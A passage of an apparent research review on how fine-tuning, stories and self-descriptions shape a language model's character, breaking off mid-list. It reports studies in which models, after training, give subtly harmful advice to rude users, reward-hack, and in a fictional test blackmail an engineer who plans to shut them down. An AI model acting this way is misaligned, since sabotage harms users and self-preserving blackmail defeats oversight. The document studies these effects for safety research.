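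The same facts can also make a model adopt the persona without any training. When Berczi and colleagues put them in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, the model's rate of identifying as Hitler rose steeply at around six facts. Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended this to nine personas and thirteen models, and adoption passed 50% within 3 to 10 facts. Models fully adopted harmless personas with almost no misalignment, but with harmful personas they expressed the figures' views on unrelated questions at rates of up to 80%. This suggests that the misalignment comes from the person described rather than from biographical text as such, although the comparison doesn't cover fine-tuning.

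Whether a model seems "broadly misaligned" also depends on the questions it is asked. With the facts in its prompt, Llama's average alignment score fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five main questions, but only from about 91 to 74 on a wider set of 38. Many of the extra questions, especially those about AI and society, have little to do with this persona's distinctive traits.

### Playing a part and believing it

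These experiments measure a model's answers, and a model can answer in character without any deeper change. Berczi and colleagues accept that models given the facts in their prompt are largely role-playing. Such models often infer that the user wants them to adopt a persona, and which one. Early experiments suggested to the researchers that fine-tuning changes a model more deeply.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for such a difference inside the network. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The 15 main personas were historical figures such as Darwin, plus generic characters from various eras. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character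 answers made it claim the right identity 98% of the time, but false beliefs from the persona's era, such as that light travels through an ether, moved only 0.05 towards true. When the researchers inserted such a belief into the model's side of the conversation and then challenged it, the model maintained it 14% of the time.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues tested a version of Llama that narrow harmful training had made broadly misaligned. On the probe, falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people behind them moved 0.28 towards true, and the model defended false claims 56% of the time. The two models were tested on different statements, so their results are only roughly comparable, and the probe may partly track how plausible a sentence sounds. Still, a model can play a historical figure almost perfectly while its internal separation of true and false hardly changes. The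 fine-tuning data here were in-character answers, not biographical facts, so it's unclear which of the two models the model trained on 90 facts would resemble.

A bigger obstacle to applying these findings to invented autobiographies is that GPT-4.1 had already learned what Hitler thought from its original training, so the 90 facts only had to identify him. A model has no such knowledge of a shopkeeper invented by a developer, so any effect of that past on the agent's behavior has to come from what the text implies about that kind of person.

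### Stories about helpful strangers

In *Story Imprinting*, Cocola, McKinney, Mayne and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about invented characters. A model wrote a dialogue between two people, then added narration to turn it into a story of 500 to 1,000 words. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant replies with one of these. All the characters are human, and the assistant's only role is to write about them.

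The main experiment used 140 everyday situations, such as planning a trip or making a parenting decision, in which one person asks another for advice. In the benign stories, both stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but from then on gives subtly harmful advice. The researchers made three training sets of 6,000 stories each, of which 0, 100 or 2,000 were sabotage stories, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 four times on each set.

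Another model then played the user in conversations about twelve new situations, in areas such as medicine, coding, finance and home safety. Each fine-tuned model had 720 conversations with polite users and 720 with users who insulted it partway through. After training with 100 sabotage stories, or 1.7% of the total, the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. With rude users, the rate was 0.3% for the original GPT-4.1 and 0.9% after training on benign stories alone. A larger share of sabotage stories raised the rate.

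This looks more like a disposition than a style. The helpers stay friendly while their advice turns harmful, whereas a surface style would change their manner and not their advice. The insults and the bad advice also take a different form in each situation, so they don't share a fixed phrase. And the pattern carried over from stories about other people to the assistant's own replies, on subjects missing from the training set. It is an if-then pattern like those Mischel and Shoda described. Compared with the model trained only on benign stories, D(c) is about +15 percentage points with rude users and zero with polite ones.

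A less sinister explanation is that training on sabotage stories may simply have made GPT-4.1 more sycophantic. When Cocola and colleagues repeated the experiment with Kimi-K2.6, that model sometimes gave harmful advice to rude users even before fine-tuning. In the transcripts they read, it seemed to treat the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and gave in. However, a separate test with a fixed set of user messages produced a similar pattern of results, which makes this explanation less likely.

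The test was narrow, since the assistant only gave advice and every trigger was an insult. If it also sabotaged users who lied or ignored its advice, that would be evidence of a general tendency to retaliate. Even with rude users, the assistant gave good advice in most conversations. The stories also show the habit itself without a past that might explain it. A closer test of an invented autobiography would use a life story that describes a helper growing up with constant ridicule but never shows any sabotage.

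### Preferences that nobody states

In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the characters never act on the trait. A helper gives good advice on either spreadsheets or emotional support, and only the narration suggests which kind of work they like. For example, their fingers might pause mid-keystroke when someone mentions a spreadsheet. Two other models checked the stories, and the researchers removed any whose narration openly stated a preference. After fine-tuning on 4,000 stories, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between pairs of tasks. It also chose between logic puzzles and finding comforting books or films, neither of which appeared in the stories.

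| Training of Kimi-K2.6 | Chooses spreadsheets over emotional support | Chooses logic over comfort media |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral stories | 43% | 36% |
| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

Compared with neutral stories, stories about liking spreadsheets made the model choose spreadsheet tasks 23 points more often and logic tasks 25 points more often, so the liking carried over fully to the new tasks. Stories about disliking spreadsheets made it choose spreadsheet tasks 27 points less often, but logic tasks only 4 points less often. By the standard of the first section, the liking resembles a general taste for analytical work, while the dislike is closer to a narrow habit. The test recorded only which task the model picked, so neither result shows whether it would put less effort into a spreadsheet it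 had to finish.

### Which characters the assistant copies

Large training sets contain many characters with conflicting habits. To find out which characters influence the assistant most, Cocola and colleagues put rival characters in the same set of 8,000 stories. When told not to do something, a helpful, polite character abruptly starts talking about bees, while a dismissive one talks about crows. A second version of the stories swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

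Kimi-K2.6 copied the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When the other character was polite but asked for help instead of giving it, the gap was smaller, with about 30% for the helpful character and 20% for the other. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that the assistant takes on more from characters who resemble it.

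When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the preference reversed, and the assistant mostly showed the dismissive character's habit. Both habits were therefore in the weights, each tied to a kind of character, and the prompt determined which appeared. The effect largely held when examples prompted a base model to adopt either persona, so it doesn't depend on chat assistant training. If a developer trains an agent on a past that makes it wary and later gives it a breezy sales persona, the wariness may stay in the weights but stop affecting what the agent does.

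The affinity effect can also reveal unexpected things about the assistant. In one set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs, sweatshirts and diplomas. GPT-4.1 copied the habits of helpers from universities such as Yale and MIT in 49.6% of conversations, and those of helpers from less prestigious universities in 21.7%. The effect also appeared with a moral view. When characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, the model gave future-focused answers to open questions 54.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% when the researchers assigned universities at random.

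A second test of those views asked the model to pick between two charities. The original GPT-4.1 chose the future-focused one 16.3% of the time. After training on stories whose characters were randomly assigned universities, it did so 69.2% of the time, compared with 71.8% when the elite characters held that view. The choice of baseline matters because most of the shift came from training on these debates at all, regardless of which characters took which side.

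### Training text as evidence about a character

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts teaches the model more than those facts. The leading explanation is the persona selection model, set out in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which acknowledges many earlier versions of the idea. It holds that a base model learns to simulate the many people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. Later training then picks out and refines one of these characters, the assistant, whose traits largely determine what users see. One can therefore predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request, since training makes the assistant more like that character.

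On this view, training text works as evidence. For two possible characters A and B, Bayes' rule gives

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(text | A) / P(text | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last ratio is how plausible A was compared with B before training, and the one before it is how much better A explains the text. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a historical persona starts at odds of one to a million, and each biographical answer is five times as likely from that persona as from the ordinary assistant. If the answers are independent evidence, six of them bring the odds to about 1 to 64, nine to about 2 to 1, and twelve to more than 200 to 1. A model following this rule would change character quite suddenly, as Llama did at around six facts.

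The rule also gives a reason why training might produce a disposition instead of a narrow habit. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which the assistant, asked to name a bird species, gives a name that went out of use after the 19th century. The model then behaved as if it were living in that century, and said there were 38 US states. A character who uses 19th-century names for birds but is otherwise modern would explain the training examples equally well. But the original training text contains many people from the 19th century and presumably nobody like that, so the broader character is much more probable before fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, a generally suspicious shopkeeper is more familiar than one who is suspicious about refunds but trusting about warranties.

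Betley and colleagues offer this to explain results they already had, and don't present it as a theory that predicts what a new training set will do. Evans adds in the 80,000 Hours interview that training on the bird names affects some models and not others. When the bird names were put in the prompt instead, even 90 examples produced almost no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues attribute this to the names not pointing to a single well-known character.

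Some of the best evidence for the persona selection model comes from experiments that change what a training example implies about the assistant while keeping its answer the same. A model trained to slip security holes into code for unsuspecting users may express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This broad effect disappears if the users in the training examples ask for insecure code. The code is equally insecure in both cases, but writing it suggests bad character only when the users are unsuspecting. Marks and colleagues also cite work on GPT-4o that found an internal feature with a strong influence on this kind of misbehaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Related work on the Assistant Axis, a measure of how assistant-like a model's internal state is, places the assistant close to helpful human professionals.

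Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the character explains. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, the network has alien aims and only plays the character. In a middle view, training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. An invented past would reliably predict the model's behaviour only to the extent that the character, and not something behind it, makes the choices.

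### The problem with human characters

*Story Imprinting* reports results that fit this account poorly. A story about a vengeful adviser, written because a user asked for it, is little evidence that the assistant is vengeful. If training examples counted only as evidence about who the assistant is, these stories should have changed how it writes fiction and little else, but it also picked up other habits. Many of these were arbitrary, such as talking about bees after hearing "don't". No familiar type of person does that, so the model can't have been selecting a ready-made character.

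Cocola and colleagues suggest a different mechanism. When a helpful character in a story is insulted, the network is in a certain internal state, and training links that state to sabotage. If an insult to the assistant puts the network in a similar enough state, the same behaviour follows. Whether the character is human or AI seems to make little difference to this similarity. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not influence the assistant significantly more than stories about people, but politeness, helpfulness and even the name on a mug made a clear difference.

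The results challenge only part of the persona selection model. The affinity effect fits very well with the model's claim that the assistant is represented with the same internal features as human characters, since changing the features of polite advisers would also change the assistant. The results give less support to the claim that training text changes the assistant by serving as evidence about it. Marks and colleagues recommend training on stories about admirable AIs, an approach that Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* and work on alignment pretraining also explore. If the affinity effect holds in full-scale training, stories about kind, competent human advisers might work as well as stories about admirable AIs, and stories about badly behaved human advisers might do as much damage as stories about badly behaved AIs.

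That remains uncertain, because real training sets dilute such stories with vast amounts of other text. *Story Imprinting* found that simple triggered habits survived when ordinary chat data was mixed in. But the tests of rival characters in a base model showed much weaker transfer when the mixture resembled pretraining text.

### How far a trained character spreads

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that fine-tuning can alter a hidden variable that governs how a model responds across tasks. They call this variable "character" and its outward expression "persona". To separate the effect of character from that of bad information, they trained copies of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, on answers to user questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Some copies learned from answers written in an evil, sycophantic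 or fabricating manner, and others from answers that were only incorrect.

The evil training produced much more malicious intent than training on incorrect answers, which produced almost none. It also left scores on a broad knowledge test nearly unchanged, while the incorrect answers lowered them, so the models hadn't become malicious by losing knowledge. All three traits also appeared in subjects outside the training data, although evil appeared more weakly. The test scored the models' replies to questions. The models learned from direct displays of a trait, without any life story, so the results don't show that a biography would have instilled it.

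Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured how far such traits spread. They trained five models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers in one subject, then counted how often the same behaviour appeared in that subject and in others. The two rates follow a simple relationship:

Φ⁻¹(p_new) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the rate in the training subject, p_new is the rate in another subject, and Φ⁻¹ converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. With made-up values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so for about 16% of questions on home repairs. If the medical rate were 90%, the home repair rate would be about 36%.

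For a given pair of subjects, models from different companies fell close to the same line. Mukherjee and colleagues also predicted each model's rates from a line fitted to the other four. This explained a median of 94% of the variation for sycophancy, but only 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

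The lines help distinguish a narrow habit from a broader tendency. Sycophancy was about as frequent in a new subject as in the training subject, so it behaved like a disposition, at least when only the subject changed. Unsafe advice carried over less completely. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved models along the same line, so any reduction in spread came mainly from weakening the trait everywhere. Training only three late layers of the network lowered the slope for unsafe advice, so the model could learn the behaviour in one subject with less of it appearing elsewhere. These results concern how much a known trait spreads, and researchers would still need to find out which trait a biography teaches.

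A trained trait may also depend on the system prompt used during training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models under various system prompts to show one of four behaviours, such as sycophancy or mentioning goblins. They compared how often each behaviour appeared under the training prompt and under others. The further a prompt had moved the model's internal state from its default persona before training, the more the behaviour depended on that prompt. The correlation averaged 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

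Zhao and colleagues then reduced this distance by training a model to respond under a "playful" prompt much as it did with no system prompt. When they next trained it to be sycophantic under the playful prompt, the gap between its sycophancy under that prompt and under others was about 6 points, down from 26. If biographies work the same way, an invented past trained under an elaborate character prompt will tend to appear only with that prompt. Training it under the default prompt would make it spread further, including into conversations where the developer didn't want it.

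## Training an assistant on accounts of its own character

A developer can shape an assistant by training it on text about the assistant itself instead of stories about other people. The text can describe what the assistant values, how it reacts to things, or how it came to be the way it is. Only the last kind of text gives the assistant an invented past, and most studies don't include it.

### Self-descriptions and invented pasts

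A self-description names traits or values. It is true if the model already behaves that way and aspirational if the developer only hopes it will. An aspirational description becomes true if training on it succeeds. An invented past describes events, such as the refund agent's loss of a month's takings, from which the model must infer traits. Training can't make these events real, so a model trained on them also learns something false about itself.

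In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small chat models partly on what the models had written about themselves. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains on documents about the character it wants Claude to have. Two other teams added text to pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added documents about well-behaved AIs. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short comments in the voice of the future assistant.

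| Study | Training text | Kind of account |
|---|---|---|
| Maiya and colleagues | First-person trait statements, then the model's own biographies, diaries, letters and backstories | Aspirational self-description with some invented past |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Documents about Claude's principles, stories about admirable AIs, advice to users | True and aspirational description, plus fiction about AIs |
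| Tice and colleagues | Articles and stories about how AIs in general behave | Aspirational description in the third person |
| Minder and colleagues | First-person reactions to web pages | Aspirational self-description with no past |

### A constitution, a teacher and 12,000 self-written texts

Maiya and colleagues begin with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The one for a humorous assistant includes a willingness to tease users gently and to joke about its own imperfections. Eight of the 11 personas are mostly about manner, such as sarcastic, poetic or over-apologetic, although the sycophantic one, which always agrees, would also give different advice. The other three concern values. One puts human flourishing first, one loves all living beings, and one hides malice in advice that looks helpful. They trained every persona into three instruction-tuned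 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The next step is distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, has the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of requests in character. The student answers the same requests without the constitution. A method called direct preference optimisation then trains the student to favour the teacher's answers over its own. For each request, training tries to reduce

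loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the teacher's answer and y⁻ is the student's original one. π is the probability that the student now gives an answer, π₀ is the same probability before training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, so the loss starts at 0.69 and falls to about 0.13 once the difference in square brackets reaches 20. The training data leave out the constitution, so the student learns to answer in character without being told to.

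The last step, introspection, produced the autobiographical material. With the constitution in its system prompt, the student responded to ten requests, 1,000 times each. The requests included a Wikipedia-style biography, a diary entry for future versions of itself to recall, a letter to an old version from before its sense of self had developed, and an account of its "personal backstory (lore)" and how this shaped its values. In its biography, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, half on whatever it liked and half with an invitation to reflect. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts.

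Only 1,000 of these texts came from the request for a backstory. The requests for a biography, a letter and a description of how the model's values had changed during training also encourage it to invent a history, since it has no record of its training. Even counting the responses to all four requests, at most a third of the texts describe a past. Maiya and colleagues did not train a version without the texts that describe a past, so nobody knows whether the invented history contributed anything beyond the effect of the plain statements of character.

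### What the character tests measured

To avoid relying on questionnaires, Maiya and colleagues tested which traits a model tends to show when given a choice. A system prompt named two traits from a list of about 150, such as pedantic and supportive, and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered an ordinary user request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. The researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait from 25,000 answers. In Elo, the chess rating system, a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten contests out of eleven.

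Training on the flourishing and loving constitutions made models less inclined to choose traits such as arrogance, while the misaligned constitution made them more argumentative and less remorseful. Because the constitutions list only the traits the developer wants, the decline in opposing traits suggests that the models learned a general character instead of ten separate habits. The three models also became more alike, with the average correlation between their trait rankings rising from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

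This is better evidence than a self-report, because the judge assesses how the model answers someone else's question. But most of the traits are ways of interacting, so a preference among them is largely about style. The same model also served as teacher and judge, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

Another test tried to make the models drop the act. The researchers took 500 new requests and added one of eight instructions to each. Some forbade role-play or appealed to the model's "real identity", and others asked for a neutral tone or the style of a standard helpful assistant. A classifier, a small language model trained to guess which of the 11 personas had produced an answer, then scored the results by

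F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of answers assigned to a persona that came from it, and recall is the share of that persona's answers that the classifier found. System prompts were brittle because models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which pushes the network's internal activity towards a trait as it generates text, was much more robust on Llama and Gemma but performed poorly on Qwen. Fine-tuning did best on average, and adding the self-written texts gave better results than distillation alone.

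The texts made a clearer difference in a two-turn test. The original model answered a request in its usual voice, and then the fine-tuned model responded to "Tell me more". The table gives the average F1 score for the second answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and self-written texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

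With distillation alone, the models more often slipped back into the voice already in the conversation. The full training mostly prevented this, which matters for an agent that takes over a conversation halfway through. However, the self-written texts also added millions of tokens of in-character training (a token is a word or part of a word). A control trained on the same amount of ordinary in-character conversation would show whether the improvement came from the models writing about themselves or just from the extra training.

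A model judge also rated the fully trained models' answers more coherent than those of prompted models in 89% of comparisons on Llama and 93% on Qwen, but only 57% on Gemma, which is within the margin of error of an even split. It rated them more coherent than the answers of steered models in between 78% and 94% of comparisons.

The classifier recognises a persona from its prose, so it may mainly be measuring a durable style. It would give the "style" agent in the refund example a perfect score for mentioning in every message that it has been burned before, even though the agent approves as many refunds as ever. Maiya and colleagues were openly aiming for a change in style, and write that character training changes "manner over content". When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and the trained personas all decline, though one persona adds a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and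 another an image of rivers carving stone. The remorseful Llama apologises at length for presuming to choose five historical dinner guests, then names Leonardo da Vinci, Albert Einstein and Frida Kahlo, all of whom the original model had also invited. These are single samples, but they are consistent with a large change in style and a small change in choices.

Staying in character under the eight instructions is also hard to interpret. If a user asks for a neutral tone and the assistant keeps joking, the persona is robust, but the assistant has also ignored a reasonable request. A model told to answer in the way that "feels most like you" may be complying when it stays in character, if that character is now its default.

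For some personas, style and conduct are hard to separate. The classifier could recognise the misaligned assistant by its bad advice, for instance. The best evidence of changed choices comes from the multiple-choice tests that Maiya and colleagues included to check general ability, where tone can't affect the score. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the misaligned persona lowered accuracy from 46% to 34% on Llama, 55% to 36% on Qwen and 44% to 36% on Gemma. Qwen also lost about 7 points with the two benevolent personas, so the misaligned character doesn't account for its whole decline. The misaligned persona's training data also included example answers with subtle errors, so it demonstrated the behaviour as well as describing it.

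A more direct test would give these models the refund task with the same eight instructions and count approvals. If the flourishing persona still treated customers differently from the original model after being told to drop all style, that difference would be a disposition.

### Descriptions of AIs in pretraining

Tice and colleagues measured models' choices, although only in written scenarios. They suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from reading about AIs that do. To test this, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only what the text said about AI. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, written as research papers, news reports, science fiction and other genres. In these documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation takes either the aligned or the misaligned action, and the text explains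 why the AI rejected the other. The researchers then gave each model a scenario and two possible actions, with a prompt identifying it as an AI assistant. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
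| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Each question in the first column had thousands of documents about similar scenarios, so the fall from 45% to 9% could partly reflect learned answers. But the improvement was about as large on the held-out questions, which came from a textbook for which the researchers generated no documents. Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model initially had only a weak preference. It's less clear what the same documents would do to a model that already had strong habits.

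All the models then went through the same post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. This gap of 25 points was down from 36 before post-training. But the model that had read about misaligned AIs also behaved better than the ordinary model after post-training, perhaps because it had learned to recognise the behaviour that post-training discouraged.

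None of these documents mention the model being trained, so it has to apply a claim about AIs in general to itself, much as the assistants in *Story Imprinting* picked up habits from human characters. It is striking that the model does this, but choosing between two written options is very different from acting.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests this kind of training in realistic chats and tool use as well as on two-option questions. The company trained a model similar to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the same documents. It did this during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. On the two-option questions, the model trained on aligned documents still did better than the one trained on misaligned documents, though by less than in the original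 study. On most of the realistic chat tests, the two scored about the same. When the models had to act with tools, neither differed on average from a model trained without the documents.

In these experiments, descriptions of good AIs changed which answer the model selected but left its actions as an agent largely unchanged. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect, and 340 million tokens may have been too few.

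### First-person comments from the start of training

Minder and colleagues added comments in the assistant's voice to about 10% of the web documents in the pretraining data. Half of these documents were harmful and half benign, measured by amount of text. To write each comment, a generator model read a constitution and the beginning of the document, then responded in the first person in about 53 tokens, citing the relevant articles of the constitution. A special marker before each comment showed that the speaker had changed. In post-training, the assistant's example answers used the same voice. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, because it attaches the character learned in pretraining to the assistant that users meet. The idea builds on the persona selection model.

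They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion, adding the comments either throughout training or only near the end. One test used two-choice moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. In the larger model, comments throughout training cut the rate of risky choices by about 18 percentage points compared with no comments. Comments added only near the end had no such effect. With comments throughout training, truthfulness and justice ranked highest in the dilemmas, while the other models favoured learning and creativity.

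This seems to conflict with *Alignment Pretraining*, where adding documents in just the last 1% of base training gave most of the benefit. The difference may be how closely the training text resembles the test. Tice and colleagues wrote documents about AIs facing dilemmas and tested the models on similar dilemmas, whereas a model trained on comments on ordinary web pages has to generalize much further. Minder and colleagues did find that comments added late were enough to make models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into harmful answers, but jailbreaks were also closer to what post-training covered.

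One of their smaller experiments resembles the comparison proposed in the first section, in which the same story is about a stranger. When the comments were in the third person, the 1.7-billion-parameter model followed the constitution hardly better than a model trained with no comments. So writing them in the first person appears to matter, at least for learning a set of principles. The experiment can't show whether this also matters for the moral dilemmas, because every training method scored about the same on them at this model size.

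The character also depended on later training. When the post-training answers were in an ordinary assistant's voice, most of the advantage on the dilemmas disappeared. When Minder and colleagues removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, the model still cited that article 21% as often as usual, while a model without the comments never did. Some of the pretraining therefore directly affected the assistant, although citing an article doesn't show that the model acts on it. Further training on chemistry texts weakened the values in all the models but left the early-comment models ahead. Resistance to jailbreaks mostly collapsed, but it recovered when the researchers mixed in one of the earlier safety examples for every 20 chemistry texts. Minder and colleagues leave open whether the persona would survive reinforcement learning. They measured choices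 from the probabilities the model gave each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

### Reasons, stories and the blackmail test

The tests in *Teaching Claude Why* come closer to what an agent does, because the model has to act, although the scenarios are fictional. In one, the model handles a company's email, and its inbox shows that an engineer is about to shut the model down and is having an affair. The test checks whether the model uses its tools to send a threat. Two related scenarios offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

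Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The average rate of misconduct across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new answers with a system prompt that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed the prompt before training. The assistant resisted in both sets of examples, but it explained its ethical reasons more fully in the second, and this difference brought the rate down to about 3%.

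A third dataset, "difficult advice", moved the dilemma from the assistant to the user. In one example, the cybersecurity architect of a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act more widely without human approval. The assistant helps him think it through but leaves the decision to the people responsible. Training on 3 million tokens of such conversations lowered the rate to about 1%. Reaching the same rate with scenarios resembling the test took around 85 million tokens. The quality of the answers mattered, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better.

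The advice data contain no tools and no threats to the assistant, so the model carried something over from conversation to action. The data also don't include a description of who the assistant is. *The Persona Selection Model* would explain the transfer by treating the advice as evidence about the sort of character who gives it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) interprets its own results similarly. It contrasts the statement "I am risk-averse", which is evidence about a character, with a rule tied to one situation.

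Kutasov and colleagues also used explicit descriptions. They trained base models on synthetic blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. They mixed in fictional stories about AIs that live up to it. After a small amount of ordinary chat training, a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This figure isn't comparable with the one for difficult advice because the starting models and tests were different.

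Some of the stories showed an AI setting healthy boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a hard conversation, and narrated what went on in its mind. The stories were not about blackmail, but adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological themes were necessary or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked. The stories are the nearest thing to an invented autobiography in this work because they give an AI character experiences and an inner life. But they are plainly fiction, and the model isn't asked to remember them as its own past.

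To test whether the effect lasted, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning, and three had also been trained on the constitutional documents. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage throughout. This is good evidence that a learned character can survive reinforcement learning, although this training rewarded the same character. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examines the harder case, in which training rewards misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods would not necessarily stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

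In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Developers routinely rename the models they build agents on, so a character trained under one name may not fully apply to those agents.

### Knowing a description without acting on it

After training on the constitution, the experimental models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained in the finished model Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude persona. Still, in their tests, the experimental models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less.

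In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini's good traits. Early versions could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Training on example conversations was more dependable, improving results on all four behavioural tests, while documents helped on most of them. The tests included a simulated therapy client with delusions and tasks with tools. The conversations also passed on unwanted habits. One batch meant to teach sensible requests for clarification produced a model that asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?".

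*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports a more troubling version of the gap. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as acceptable for a well-behaved AI. The model endorsed this view even under hostile questioning. If it had really absorbed the view, learning to cheat on coding tasks should not have made it misbehave elsewhere. But it misbehaved elsewhere more than a model that had never read the documents.

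The effect of a description also depends on the examples that follow it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they first read different descriptions. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in an invented setting and then looked for its limits. Their models read 190 million tokens about trading-ship dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter instead of maximising profit. The models then trained on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time.

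The same model was less likely to follow rules that appeared in the documents but never in the example decisions. After training on examples that taught it the other rules perfectly, it followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. The benefit was smaller when the documents said that the rules were obeyed but gave no examples. A life story that calls its narrator cautious may therefore have less effect than one that shows the narrator being cautious.

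Baines and colleagues also replaced 164 (2%) of the neutral example decisions with ones that favoured profit. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions showed similar knowledge of the charter and expressed a preference for following its rules over making money about equally often.

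## From self-description to action in new tasks

The ship-dispatching models described their charter equally well whether or not they went on to follow it. A persona in the prompt can mislead a developer in the same way. The easiest check is to talk to the model, but that won't show whether its choices have changed or whether any change carries over to another task.

### Testing what models report about themselves

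In *The Personality Illusion*, Pengrui Han, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and stick to a goal. The models then did text versions of four psychological tasks:

- **Risk:** the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.
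- **Bias:** the model matches the names of social groups with words such as "good" and "bad".
- **Honesty:** the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence twice, which shows whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether the two ratings agree.
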